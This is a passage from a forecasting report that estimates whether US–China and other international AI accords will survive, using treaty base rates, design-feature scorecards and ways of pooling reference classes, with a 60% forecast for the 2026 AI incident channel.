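But most of these accords are too young for that figure to mean much. The three US–China accords of 2026 (the dialogue, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding) are three of the ten survivors, but their combined age was less than ten months in early December. Statisticians call such cases censored because observation stopped before the accords ended.

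A hazard rate corrects for part of this. If we count the Geneva talks as ended after a year of silence, the 11 accords have lasted about 22 years in total with one ending, a rate of 4.5% a year. At that rate, 87% would survive three years. But with only one ending, the true rate could be as high as 25% a year, in which case only 42% would survive three years.

An accord is also probably less likely to fail in its first months than afterward. Leaders who have just announced an agreement have a reason to make it look successful. The events that ended earlier agreements, such as a change of president or a military crisis, usually come later.

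The change of American president in January 2025 tested eight of the 11 accords. All but the stalled Geneva talks survived, but the United States did less in several of them. It refused to sign the Paris and A Coruña texts. When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against. The American AI safety institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, and the international network of institutes did the same in December 2025. A survival rate would not reflect these changes because the accords still exist.

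The 2026 accords have faced one strain so far. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry said this violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. But on 24 November it extended its pause on export restrictions for several critical minerals, and the two leaders were still due to meet again in December. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before the Communist Party's congress in 2027, so Beijing's restraint now is weak evidence of how it will respond to new chip controls in 2028.

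Only four of the accords are old enough to show whether they lasted three years. The Bletchley and REAIM series both held summits in 2026, the Geneva talks stopped, and it is debatable whether the Political Declaration is still in use. Laplace's rule gives a three-year survival rate of 50% if the Declaration is no longer in use and 67% if it is. The rate rises to 83% if the September dialogue also counts as a revival of the Geneva talks. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, so for a new US–China accord on AI, the 67% from the seven older US–China agreements is still a better starting point than the 91%.

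## Which design features predict survival, and how do AI accords score?

The 67% starting estimate for a new US–China accord does not reflect the accord's terms, such as whether it has penalties, inspections or an end date. A forecaster who knew which features are associated with longer survival could adjust the estimate after reading a draft.

*(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, reports how common each design feature is in her random sample, which had grown to 234 agreements. She did not study whether the agreements succeeded, so evidence linking features to outcomes has to come from other studies, and most of it concerns compliance or effect rather than survival.

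### Penalties, checks and precise wording

The evidence is strongest for penalties. Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only one of four design choices that their team linked to better results. The other three, mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency, showed no association. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 53 treaties. Their finding is also about treaties' effects, not their survival. A penalty can reduce an agreement's membership, as when Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before its 30% penalty could apply.

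Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements in Koremenos's sample have formal penalties, but far fewer of the security and environmental ones do. Koremenos (2014) notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment provisions, although its members face a serious risk of cheating. She argues that governments sometimes deliberately omit penalties because everyone understands that punishment would follow. A forecaster who read only the treaty's text would not have expected the sanctions on Iran and North Korea.

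Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring, which ranges from self-reporting to checks by an outside body. An intergovernmental organisation has a formal monitoring role in 63% of disarmament agreements, but in less than a quarter of other security agreements. In many treaties, "oversight" means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is much weaker than sending inspectors to undeclared sites. This may explain why Poirier and Hoffman's finding on oversight seems to conflict with the nuclear record, where stronger inspections went with fewer known failures.

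Precise wording makes a breach easier to see but a text harder to agree on. Governments negotiating the American Convention on Human Rights argued at length over its right to life, and agreed only after adding "in general" before "from the moment of conception". In the study of European rivers, binding agreements with precise obligations and monitoring did best. The Phase One trade deal was just as precise, but its targets were missed within a year.

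### End dates, exits and notice

Most agreements in the sample have an end date, including over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Koremenos argues that governments often won't sign an agreement without a limited term when they are very unsure how it will turn out. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to an initial 25-year term for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a compromise with the states that had no nuclear weapons.

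Of the six nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow that entered into force, the two of unlimited length both ended by withdrawal, and none of the four with fixed terms did. Six cases can't show that the terms caused this difference, but a forecaster should first compare a question's closing date with the accord's end date.

Finke surveyed how treaties comparable to an AI limit end and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty can end. Their terms on ending mainly set out how a single state may leave early.

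| Treaty | Planned length | Notice needed to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody |
| START I | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 1 year | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 1 year, after a 3-year wait | United States, twice |
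| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Unlimited | 1 year, after a 4-year wait | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936 at least | 2 years | Japan |

Treaties with longer withdrawal notice periods did not have fewer departures. No members left the three treaties with the shortest notice periods, while two of the four requiring a year or more each lost a major power.

Exit clauses are too common to help a forecaster much. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70% of a sample of 234 agreements and escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend its obligations, in 19%. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date.

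In theory, an exit clause can either strengthen or weaken an agreement. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares it to an insurance policy. It persuades more governments to join and to accept deeper commitments, but it also lets them leave when compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect that will invest less in the deal. If leaving is too hard, governments may refuse to sign, or may sign and then cheat. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial degree of cooperation. This may be consistent with Helfer's claim about deeper commitments, because the model concerns the risk that a government will renege, which exists even when a treaty has no exit clause. Helfer is comparing treaties that offer a legal way out with those that don't.

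Governments that expect to be outvoted are the most likely to want an exit. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014, and found exit clauses more often where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. They also warn that an unused clause may still have an effect, because stronger members may restrain themselves to keep weaker ones from using it.

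Notice periods are usually six or twelve months. *Exit, No Exit* (Helfer, Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found longer notice periods in agreements whose parties have a reason to cheat, and longer waiting periods where a government might later go back on its commitment. Donald Trump announced the American exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's waiting period meant it could not take effect until November 2020. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the Paris Agreement with the International Monetary Fund, which members may leave at any time, and the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

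Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal from a cap on the computing power used to train AI. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction started could respond in time. Four months is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

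The proposal's notice period suits a government that needs to leave better than one that stays. American and Chinese companies already own large data centres, so either country could start a huge training run on the day its notice expired, after giving the other only four months to prepare. Koremenos and Nau's pattern also points to a longer notice period, because a cap on AI gives both sides a strong reason to cheat.

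Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up by accepting terms that make leaving harder. If Beijing expects to close the gap in AI, it will probably want a concession in return for accepting a long notice period for withdrawal.

### Revising the text and losing a party

Governments routinely revise agreements, and they modified 248 in 2013 alone. The evidence that revision procedures affect survival comes from only a handful of cases. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up required cuts without a new ratification, while Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates to Wassenaar's control lists. Both agreements are still in force, but only Montreal's rules have stayed up to date. A poor revision procedure may therefore reduce an accord's effectiveness more than its chance of survival,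 at least until one party decides that an outdated accord isn't worth keeping.

The number of parties affects survival directly, because either side can end a two-party accord. If each side independently had a 2% chance of leaving each year (an invented rate), the accord would have an 82% chance (0.98^10) of lasting five years. An accord among 20 states would almost certainly outlast its first exit, so the probability that it survives can be much higher than the probability that every signatory stays.

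### Why a feature may predict without causing

Governments choose the terms of their agreements, and the reasons for their choices also affect whether the agreements survive. A cautious government asks for weak obligations and an easy exit, and is also more likely to leave. In the invented figures below, an easy exit clause has no effect on survival.

| | Lasted ten years, with an easy exit | Lasted ten years, without one |
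|---|---|---|
| Agreements between committed governments | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Agreements between cautious governments | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| All agreements | 58 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Committed governments keep 90% of their agreements and cautious ones keep 50%, with or without the clause. The overall rate is still 24 percentage points lower for agreements with the clause, because cautious governments ask for it four times as often.

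Koremenos finds that governments usually write penalties into agreements that need them to deter cheating. Agreements with penalties therefore tend to cover harder problems, and a simple comparison with agreements that lack them would make penalties look less useful than they are.

Negotiators might therefore achieve nothing by deleting the exit clause from a draft. A forecaster can still treat the clause as a sign of caution and lower the survival estimate, but only if the parties to the AI accord chose it for the same reasons governments did in the past, rather than copying it from a standard template.

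### Depth, and why compliance looks so good

*Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that compliance with treaties is often high because the treaties ask for little. Governments mostly sign agreements that require small departures from what they would have done anyway, and such agreements need hardly any enforcement. High compliance with them therefore doesn't show that governments would keep an agreement requiring large departures without enforcement. The paper was responding to scholars who had taken high compliance as a sign that treaties need little enforcement, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who argued that governments come to comply largely through continued discussion with one another.

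A simplified version of the argument fits in one condition. A government complies if

*p* × *F* ≥ *g* × *d*

where *p* is the chance that others detect a violation, *F* is the cost of the punishment, *d* is the agreement's depth, and *g* is the gain from cheating for each unit of depth. With invented values of 50% for *p*, 40 for *F* and 5 for *g*, governments will keep agreements up to a depth of 4. An agreement of depth 8 would need either certain detection or twice the punishment. If negotiators know this, they will sign agreements of depth 4 or less, and a researcher who studies signed agreements will find excellent compliance.

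Koremenos partly agrees. She argues that when each government would do best by cheating while the other complies, neither will comply without suitable penalties or a way to settle disputes, however much they talk.

An agreement's depth can also change. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* examines why weak agreements often become more constraining. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol, agreed two years later, did. A shallow AI accord could likewise be a first step, although the 54 American framework agreements on trade and investment led to very little.

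### A draft treaty at the deep end

No government has signed a deep AI accord, so the best example is a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers at this non-profit think that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction.

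The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Some models released by 2025 were already over the limit, including R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

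The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. They think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor chips. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the forbidden project. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

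Scher and colleagues want the limits to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades, and doubt that five years would be enough. Finke's agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Governments would probably find Finke's agreement easier to sign, but developers who expected it to lapse could spend the five years preparing to scale up.

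### Scoring five texts

*A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements* used fixed criteria to grade ten agreements on cross-border conservation areas in southern Africa, and all ten got the lowest grade for regional enforcement. The scorecard below also uses fixed criteria, with zero to two points for each of five.

| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | None in the text | Each party decides whether to punish | The text lists penalties |
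| Checks | None | Self-reports, or an auditor the party hires | Independent inspectors or data |
| Precision | No conduct is clearly a breach | Some promises have a yes-or-no test | The main promises do |
| Updating | No way to change the rules | All parties must agree | A majority or small council can change them for everyone |
| Loss of a party | One exit ends the accord | One exit would badly weaken it | The accord could carry on |

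It leaves out end dates, which a forecaster can check directly, and exit clauses, because the evidence doesn't show which way they count.

| Text | Penalties | Checks | Precision | Updating | Loss of a party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Council of Europe convention | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| White House Accord | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
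| US–China incident channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Several scores are judgment calls. The draft treaty gets no point for surviving the loss of a party because it could hardly survive if the United States or China left, even with a hundred other members. The Council of Europe convention gets a point for checks because its parties must report to one another. The Accord also gets one because it has auditors, although the companies choose them. The incident channel gets no point for precision because the two governments have not published what counts as an incident.

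The scorecard so far treats a promise to meet and a promise to stop training large models as equally hard to keep. A depth rating from 0 to 3 can correct this. Level 0 covers meetings and statements, level 1 covers new procedures or disclosures, level 2 covers changes to what the parties build, buy or use, and level 3 covers stopping something they value highly. Each level above 0 subtracts points from the accord's score, because a deeper accord needs a stronger design to survive.

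| Text | Design score | Depth level | Minus 1 point per level | Minus 3 points per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 8 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Council of Europe convention | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| White House Accord | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| US–China incident channel | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The draft treaty stays first with the small deduction for depth but drops to fourth with the large one. The Bletchley Declaration then comes first because it requires almost nothing. If the scores measured effect instead of survival, depth would add points, and the draft treaty would come first by a wide margin with either weight.

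Nobody has the data to set the size of the deduction for depth, but the seven older US–China agreements allow a crude check. By the same criteria, Phase One gets 7 points for design and a depth level of 2, while the military maritime talks get 2 points and a level of 0. The talks were still going after 27 years, while Phase One's targets expired unmet after two. Only the larger deduction scores the talks higher than Phase One, by 2 points to 1. But it is easy to fit a deduction to two cases with known outcomes, and a different pair might favour the smaller one.

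The totals also depend on debatable classifications. One could argue that the Council of Europe convention will change how public authorities use AI and should therefore be raised to depth level 2. Its total would then equal the draft treaty's under the larger deduction.

The score leaves out the chance that a text will be signed, which matters most for the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist, and propose reaching it in stages. Advocates wrote its terms, whereas governments or companies accepted the terms of the other four texts. Weak terms in those four may be signs of caution, but the draft's strong terms don't show how committed Washington or Beijing would be. If the two governments ever negotiated it, they would probably change the features that earned its 8 points.

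Turning a score into a probability would require having people score a few hundred past agreements without knowing how each one ended, and then counting how many survived at each score. Until someone does that, a forecaster can use the scorecard to compare successive drafts of the same accord, but should adjust the base rate by only a few points based on the score.

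## How can several reference classes be combined into one forecast?

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, published a worked example of combining several reference classes into one forecast for an AI accord. Under his accord, the United States and China would ban training runs likely to produce dangerous AI systems and verify the ban with inspections and monitored chips. Guest assumed that officials and the public had become alarmed enough about extreme risks to make drastic measures possible. He estimated how long governments would take from that point to sign the accord, not whether it would last.

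### Five classes of negotiation

Guest started from the average negotiating time in five classes of past agreements, and gave each class a weight.

| Class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Weight × mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
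| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| All | 100% | | 4.54 |

The safeguards class has a fifth of the weight but contributes 41% of the total. The weighted average of the other four is 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or 3.3 years.

There is a good case for leaving out safeguards agreements, which let the IAEA inspect a country's nuclear material. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to conclude one. Guest timed these agreements from the date a country joined the treaty to the date its safeguards entered into force, but timed the other classes from the start of formal talks, or from the first written proposal, to signature. The 9.4 years for safeguards therefore include any period before talks began and any delay after signature. However, this is the only class made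 up entirely of inspection agreements, and an AI limit would need inspections. Halving its weight to 10% would be a reasonable compromise, and gives a combined forecast of 3.9 years.

Guest adjusted his figure of 4.5 years down to about 4 because he expected frightened governments to negotiate faster than usual. He gave a 90% chance that the true figure lies between two and eight years. Some considerations suggested a longer time, such as governments stalling to learn more about which safety measures work.

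He later corrected the table, because the column of means had originally shown the longest time in each class. Readers could have caught the mistake by multiplying each weight by its entry in that column, since the products would have added up to more than 4.5.

Every agreement in the last class also appears in the one above it, so half of the total weight rests partly on the same cases. Guest acknowledged that this makes the spread of his combined data, 2.1 to 9.4 years, too narrow.

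He had no reference class for one step. He searched for data on how often proposed agreements are actually made, and was over 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset, so he relied on judgment. Given the alarm and a strong push by advocates, he estimated a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to offer China, and a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. Multiplying these gives 42%, which he rounded to 40%.

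Guest assumed that these negotiations would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. Konken and Lee found that 31% to 52% of the economic talks they counted failed, which suggests that this assumption is optimistic. Applying those failure rates would reduce the 42% to between 20% and 29%.

In a follow-up report, another researcher put the chance that such an agreement could come in time to matter at 40% or more. The researcher first guessed that talks would take one or two years, but used Guest's estimate of four because Guest had studied the question in more depth. The doubtful safeguards class therefore influenced a second forecast, and readers of that forecast could easily have missed its influence.

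Neither forecast can be scored yet. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (May 2026) quoted Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, as saying that almost no American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on AI governance. If he was right, Guest's four-year period had not yet started.

### When to discard a class

A reference class can measure the right thing and still mislead if whatever caused its pattern has stopped. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* gives three examples from AI forecasting agents, which research a question and then estimate a probability.

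The EU had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. An agent twice gave a 95% chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year, but none came until March 2026. The September changes were a complete overhaul, timed to a legal deadline in October, so there was little left to amend. The agent had found this information but dismissed a pause as contrary to "established patterns".

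In October 2025, the Argentine peso fell 6.5% in five days. An agent gave an 85% chance that the fall would reach 8% by the end of the year, although an election six days away was likely to strengthen the currency. The peso rallied by about 10% the day after the vote and ended the year down about 5%. Another agent gave a 25% chance that turnout in New York's mayoral election would reach 1.3 million, because turnout had not reached that level since 2001. The races since then had been uncompetitive, and this one drew 2.2 million voters.

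FutureSearch, which sells forecasting tools, picked these three cases from among failures. It reports seeing too much reliance on patterns more often than too little, but gives no count. Three failures can't show that forecasters generally rely on patterns too much, and the agents' successes may well have come from the same habit.

The examples suggest that, before using a class, the forecaster can write down what produced its outcomes and ask whether that cause will still operate during the forecast period. The forecaster should drop the class if the cause will no longer operate, but can keep it at a lower weight if the cause will only be weaker.

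The test is easy to abuse because a forecaster can explain away almost any failure. Two of the seven older US–China agreements were no longer in use after three years: the 2014 climate announcement, which failed after a change of president, and Phase One, whose purchase targets expired. A forecaster could exclude both because an incident channel has no purchase targets and no new president is due to take office before the end of 2028. That would leave five successes out of five.

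One safeguard is to remove a case only for a reason fixed in advance, such as a date or a legal rule. The presidential term is such a reason because the next inauguration is on 20 January 2029, although Trump is 80 and an earlier change is possible. Phase One should stay, because any agreement can lose its purpose. That leaves five of six, which raises the estimate from Laplace's rule from 67% to (5 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 75%.

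### Ways of pooling

The weighted average that Guest applied to numbers of years also works for probabilities. If one class gives 50% and another gives 80%, and the forecaster trusts them equally, the combined estimate is 65%.

The main alternative is to average log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each estimate's odds, averages the logarithms, and converts the result back to a probability. For estimates of 50% and 80%, the odds are 1 and 4, the pooled odds are 2, and the pooled probability is 67%.

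Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds differ most when some estimates are close to 0% or 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. The essay favours averaging probabilities.

Advocates of averaging log odds cite two large comparisons on forecasts with known outcomes, in which it did better than both the plain average and the median. It also gives the same result whether the forecaster applies an update to each estimate before pooling or to the pooled figure afterwards. If new evidence doubles the odds, for example, the 50% and 80% estimates give 80% either way. With plain averages, updating first gives 78% and updating afterwards gives 79%.

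In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the choice of pooling rule depends on the situation and the stakes. The plain average is correct if exactly one of the estimates comes from the right model and the forecaster doesn't know which. Reference classes meet this condition only partly. A US–China AI channel might behave like other US–China agreements or like other crisis hotlines, which favours the plain average, but it could also behave partly like each. When the estimates are all between 60% and 90%, the choice of method changes the answer by less than four percentage points.

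Some forecasters then push the pooled figure further from 50%, reasoning that people with different evidence would be more certain if they shared it. That reasoning doesn't apply to classes that contain many of the same cases.

The weights are harder to justify than the method. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from several AI models, estimates the weights for both methods from the models' past forecasts. That requires a long record of questions with known answers, and hardly any questions about AI accords have known answers yet. Until more do, forecasters have to set the weights by judging which past cases are most similar.

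### Drawing small classes towards the general rate

The reference class most similar to the incident channel is earlier US–China talks on AI. Its only member is the talks held once, in Geneva in 2024, so its survival rate is 0%. In a log-odds pool, including a class with a 0% rate makes the combined forecast 0%, however little weight that class has.

A forecaster can avoid this by pulling a small class's rate towards the rate of a larger class that contains it or resembles it:

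adjusted rate = (*k* + *m* × *r*) ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Here *k* is the number of successes among *n* cases, *r* is the general rate, and *m* is the weight given to the general rate, measured in imaginary cases. Laplace's rule sets *r* to 50% and *m* to 2. For the Geneva talks, the natural general rate is 75%, the rate for other US–China agreements. With *m* at 4, the adjusted rate is (0 + 4 × 0.75) ÷ 5, or 60%. It is 50% with *m* at 2 and 68% with *m* at 10.

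*m* should be low if classes of this kind usually differ a lot from one another, because the general rate is then a poor guide to any one of them. Statisticians can estimate *m* from many classes, but there are too few here, so 4 is a guess.

### A forecast for the incident channel

The question is whether the US–China AI incident channel, which the two governments announced in September 2026, will still be in use at the end of 2028. Here it counts as in use if the public record shows that the governments sent a message, ran a test or held a staff meeting through it during 2028. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and they could merge the AI channel with those. A merged channel counts if it still handles AI incidents.

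The period from the announcement to the end of 2028 is 27 months, or 2.25 years, so every rate has to be converted to that length of time. A yearly hazard rate *h* gives a survival chance of (1 − *h*)^2.25. A three-year survival rate has to be raised to the power of 2.25 ÷ 3, or 0.75. Both conversions assume a constant risk.

| Class | Rate from the record | Chance of lasting 27 months | Use it? |
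|---|---|---|---|
| Other US–China agreements | 75% over three years | 81% | Yes |
| Earlier US–China talks on AI | 60% over three years, after adjustment | 68% | Yes |
| AI accords since 2023 | 4.5% end each year | 90% | Yes |
| Crisis channels between rivals | 83% over three years | 87% | Yes |
| Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow | 5.8% end each year | 87% | No |
| Multilateral treaties | 0.26% lose a first member each year | 99% | No |
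| Export control regimes | 0.6% end each year | 99% | No |

The crisis channels are the Washington–Moscow hotline, the centres the two countries set up during the Cold War to reduce nuclear risks, and the US–China maritime talks and defence hotline. All four were in use after three years, so Laplace's rule gives a new channel an 83% chance of lasting that long. These channels are famous, so the class may leave out others that failed with little notice.

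The last three classes fail the test of cause. Treaties between Washington and Moscow ended over missiles and the growth of third countries' arsenals, which have little to do with whether officials answer a phone. The count of multilateral treaties excludes two-party agreements. Export control regimes last because their members want to keep technology from outsiders. Including all three with equal weights would raise the pooled figure from 82% to 87%, mostly because two of them have rates near 100%.

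The Geneva class is harder to judge, because only part of what held those talks back has gone away. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but the team wasn't very interested. Alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, changed that in the spring of 2026. But China still objects to the export controls, so the class stays in the forecast with a low weight.

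The weights are 50% for other US–China agreements, 30% for crisis channels, and 10% each for earlier AI talks and AI accords since 2023. The AI accords get little weight because most are too recent to have failed. The weighted average is 82%, and pooling by log odds gives 83%.

The maritime talks and the defence hotline matter more than these weights suggest because both appear in two classes. They are two of the six US–China cases and two of the four crisis channels, so together they account for 32% of the pool (0.5 × 2/6 + 0.3 × 2/4).

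### Adjusting once

Many facts about the channel might seem to call for a lower figure, but the classes already reflect most of them.

| Consideration | Do the rates already include it? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis over Taiwan or trade could stop contact | Yes, such crises interrupted several of the US–China agreements | None |
| The agreement has no inspections and no penalties | Yes, hardly any of the closest cases had either | None |
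| The governments might use the channel without saying so | Yes, the record of past agreements also depends on public reports | None |
| No change of president is due before the end of 2028 | Yes, after removing the 2014 climate announcement | None |
| The two countries are fighting over the technology the channel covers | Only partly, through the Geneva talks | Down 2 points |
| The channel is not known to be running | No | A separate step |

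The US–China class already counts a suspension at the three-year mark as a failure, so lowering the forecast again for the risk of suspension would penalise a channel twice for the same crisis. The maritime talks show how easily this could happen. China suspended them from August 2022 to April 2024, so they would have counted as out of use in a question that closed at the end of 2022 or 2023, though they are active today. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the two sides have met twice a year since the talks resumed, most recently in Shanghai during the November 2026 summit. The same applies to the trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

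The chip dispute, which flared up again just before the November summit, justifies a small cut to the forecast because it concerns AI itself. An alert about a serious incident could also reveal a weakness in a company's model to the other side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Shared alarm, however, supports a higher forecast. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, which would give officials more reason to stay in contact. These effects lower the forecast from 82% to 80%, but the two-point cut is a judgment because no past rate gives their size.

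That 80% applies only if the channel starts working. The US–China agreements in the class had all gone into use, so their rate doesn't include the risk that this one never does. Three of governments' earlier promises to create AI bodies had a clear outcome, and governments kept all three, which gives 80% by Laplace's rule. But Triolo says both governments first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. The one AI promise that governments clearly failed to keep was also about agreeing on thresholds, for severe risk. Adding it makes the record three out of four, or 67% by Laplace's rule. A 75% chance that the channel starts working before the end of 2028 is between 67% and 80%.

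The forecast is therefore 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%.

### How much the weights matter

| Weights | Pooled rate | After the 2-point cut | Forecast, with a 75% chance of starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights | 82% | 80% | 60% |
| Main weights, pooled by log odds | 83% | 81% | 61% |
| Equal weights for the four classes | 82% | 80% | 60% |
| Half on each of the two US–China classes | 74% | 72% | 54% |
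| Half on AI accords, half on crisis channels | 89% | 87% | 65% |

Switching between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds moves the forecast by one percentage point, and plausible changes to the weights move it by about five. The chance of starting matters as much as the weights. Raising it from 67% to 80% raises the main forecast from 54% to 64%. The forecast ranges from 44%, using the least favourable class and the lower chance, to 70%, using the most favourable class and the higher chance.

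That range of 44% to 70% doesn't include the uncertainty within each class. Five successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 92%, and removing one case leaves even less data. Reporting a forecast of 60.2% would imply far more precision than this record can support.

News about whether the channel is running would change the forecast more than any refinement of the method. If both governments confirmed a test call, the chance of starting would become 100% and the forecast would rise to 80%. Suppose instead that the channel has not started by the end of June 2027. If two-thirds of channels that eventually start would have done so by then (an invented share), only 25 points of the original 75 remain, which equals the 25% chance that it never starts. The chance of starting therefore falls from 75% to 50%, and the forecast drops to 40%.

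## What have crowds and experts forecast, and how well?

The 60% forecast for the incident channel comes mostly from the record of past agreements. Other people's forecasts of AI accords provide a check on this outside view, and most of them are on three websites. Metaculus collects probabilities from volunteers and combines them. On Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Manifold works in much the same way but with play money.

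### Signing a treaty and being party to one

Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) opened in March 2024 and covers a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A companion question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks whether the two countries will sign one. Countries normally sign a treaty before they ratify it and become parties, so signing by any given year should be more likely.

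| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sign, December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Both are parties, October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 57% | 52% | 53% |
| Both sign, August 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both are parties, August 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Second row as a share of the first | 62% | 63% | – |

The August 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which lists 26 forecasters for signing and 22 for membership. The forecasts are consistent, since signing is always more likely than membership. They imply that if the two countries sign a treaty by a given year, there is a 52% to 63% chance that both will be parties by then. Six of the eight nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow (75%) entered into force. A lower figure for AI makes sense because presidents now send the Senate few treaties, and a treaty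 signed just before the deadline would have no time to get through the Senate.

That time lag should matter less as the deadline moves further away. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of signed treaties gain both parties, always two years after signature. Given the August 2025 forecasts for signing, the share should then rise from about 47% by 2030 to about 70% by 2035, but in the actual forecasts it barely changes. Forecasters may have applied a flat discount to signing without considering timing, or expected an early treaty to lapse before 2035. With so few forecasters, the pattern could easily be noise, since changing each membership forecast by three or four percentage points would remove the mismatch.

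The signing forecasts also fell, from 70% to 50% for 2040 in about eight months. The shorter time remaining explains only one or two percentage points of that drop. Metaculus' January 2025 copy of the question had 19 forecasters, so a few new ones could have moved the forecast a lot.

Neither question requires a strong treaty. A UN convention that only made governments report their largest training runs would count if both countries joined, because it would "monitor" AI development.

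### Would they agree to limit AI?

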